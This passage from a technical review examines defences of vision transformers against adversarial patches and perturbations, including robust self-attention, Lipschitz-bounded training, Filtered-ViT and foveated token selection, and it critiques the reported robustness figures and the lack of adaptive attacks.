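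### Limiting influence while keeping the field global

Other defences let every token attend to every other token but limit the influence of any single one. Examples include the attention smoothing of Gu and colleagues and the capped attention for segmentation. If such limits remove most of the weakness, narrowing the receptive field is unnecessary.

*Defending Against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) replaces the weighted average in attention with an aggregation that detects and masks outlying tokens. It does so because one token with an extreme value can shift a weighted average by any amount, even when its weight is small. For example, if 196 tokens have the value 0 and one has the value 1,000, their average is 5.1 but their median is 0.

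The protection weakens when a patch covers many tokens, or when the attacker keeps the patch's features just inside the range the layer accepts. Measuring the second weakness requires an attack that optimises the patch through the detection step.

Mao and colleagues multiply each attention score by a learned number that depends only on the positions of the two tokens, so the model can give less weight to pairs of positions that are rarely useful together. An attacker can't change these numbers, but can still raise the scores they multiply. Applying the method in ten blocks of a small transformer raised accuracy under the FGSM attack only from 34.8% to 35.3%. The attack accounted for the defence by using the defended model's gradients, but FGSM is a weak attack.

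A Lipschitz bound is stricter, because it limits what any attacker can do. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) maintained such a bound throughout training in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴.

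A bound that large is no useful guarantee of robustness, although the model's real sensitivity may be far lower. The bound gets so large because the bounds on successive layers multiply, so even a factor of 2 per layer becomes 4,096 after 12 layers.

### Filtering the image first

Filtered-ViT adds a filter in front of the strip defence. The filter replaces each pixel with a kind of median of its neighbours, in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. It gives more weight to neighbours that are close, similar in colour, and important according to an attention map. It then combines the three results, favouring the window whose pixels are most alike.

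Khanal and colleagues report that Filtered-ViT reached a robust accuracy of 53.2% with one adversarial patch covering 1% of the image, about nine points above the smoothed ViT. With four such patches in the corners, Filtered-ViT reached 46.3% and the smoothed ViT 31.2%.

There are reasons to doubt these figures. A patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, so a 7-pixel window in the middle of it contains only patch pixels, and their median is one of the attacker's colours or close to one. The filter may spoil the fine pattern of a patch optimised without it, but an attacker who accounted for the filter during optimisation could use a smoother pattern. Khanal and colleagues don't say whether their attacker did this.

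The filter also weakens the certificate. The count of affected strips is valid only if a patch changes just the strips it overlaps. If the attention map is computed from the whole image, a patch in one corner can change how the filter treats pixels in the opposite corner, and so can affect every strip.

The clean accuracies are also odd, because they fall from 85.1% with one 1% patch to 67.5% with one 4% patch even though clean images contain no patches. Unless Khanal and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting, these figures must reflect something besides accuracy on unaltered images.

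### Selecting tokens

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which selects the tokens that take part in attention. Small convolutions first give each token information from its surroundings at three scales. A linear layer then selects or rejects each token. Selected tokens attend to each other, while the rest skip the block unchanged and can take part in a later one.

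The field can still span the image, because chosen tokens may be far apart. A training target controls roughly how many tokens each block selects. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Akkaya and colleagues averaged accuracy over 12 attacks and one test with random noise. The last two columns show two of the attacks, both with ε = 8/255 and ten steps:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average of 13 tests | Self-adjusting PGD | Attack with momentum |
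|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| FDT, all tokens | 84.5% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| FDT, target of half | 81.9% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| FDT, target of a fifth | 75.4% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

Selecting fewer tokens looks like a strong defence on average, but a weaker one in the last column. Both attacks are allowed the same changes, so if momentum reduces accuracy to 16.6%, the 46.7% under self-adjusting PGD mostly reflects that attack's failure to find damaging changes. With a target of half the tokens, the model keeps 3.1% accuracy, hardly better than DeiT-S. The average also includes random noise, under which DeiT-S scores 74.8% even without token selection.

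FDT raises the average by six points even when it uses all tokens, so part of the improvement doesn't come from selection. This version differs from DeiT-S mainly in its added convolutions. Mao and colleagues likewise found that adding convolution to a transformer helped while attention stayed global.

Akkaya and colleagues did not test fully adaptive attacks. The model's yes-or-no selection has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth substitute during training. They ran the attacks without the substitute, so the attacker had no direct information about how to change the selection. An attacker who used the substitute could look for small changes that make the model skip the object itself.
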